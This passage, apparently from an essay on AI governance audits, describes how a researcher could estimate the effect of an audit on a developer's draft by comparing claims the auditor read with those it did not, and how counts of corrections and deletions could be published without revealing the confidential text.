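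Comparing a draft with the final text is the most direct way to see what changed during an audit, but lawyers, engineers and managers also edit drafts, and their edits are the main confounder. A researcher can estimate the effect of those edits from the parts that the auditor did not read. Suppose a draft has 80 claims and the auditor reads a random 40. If the developer changes 12 of those and 6 of the other 40, ordinary editing probably explains about 6 of the 12 changes, and the audit explains the rest.

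The researcher would also have to record whether each change was a correction or a deletion, since deletions reduce coverage. The accord gives outsiders no right to see a draft, and OpenAI treats its drafts as confidential. An auditor could still publish how many claims the developer corrected, made more specific, made vaguer or deleted, without revealing their text.
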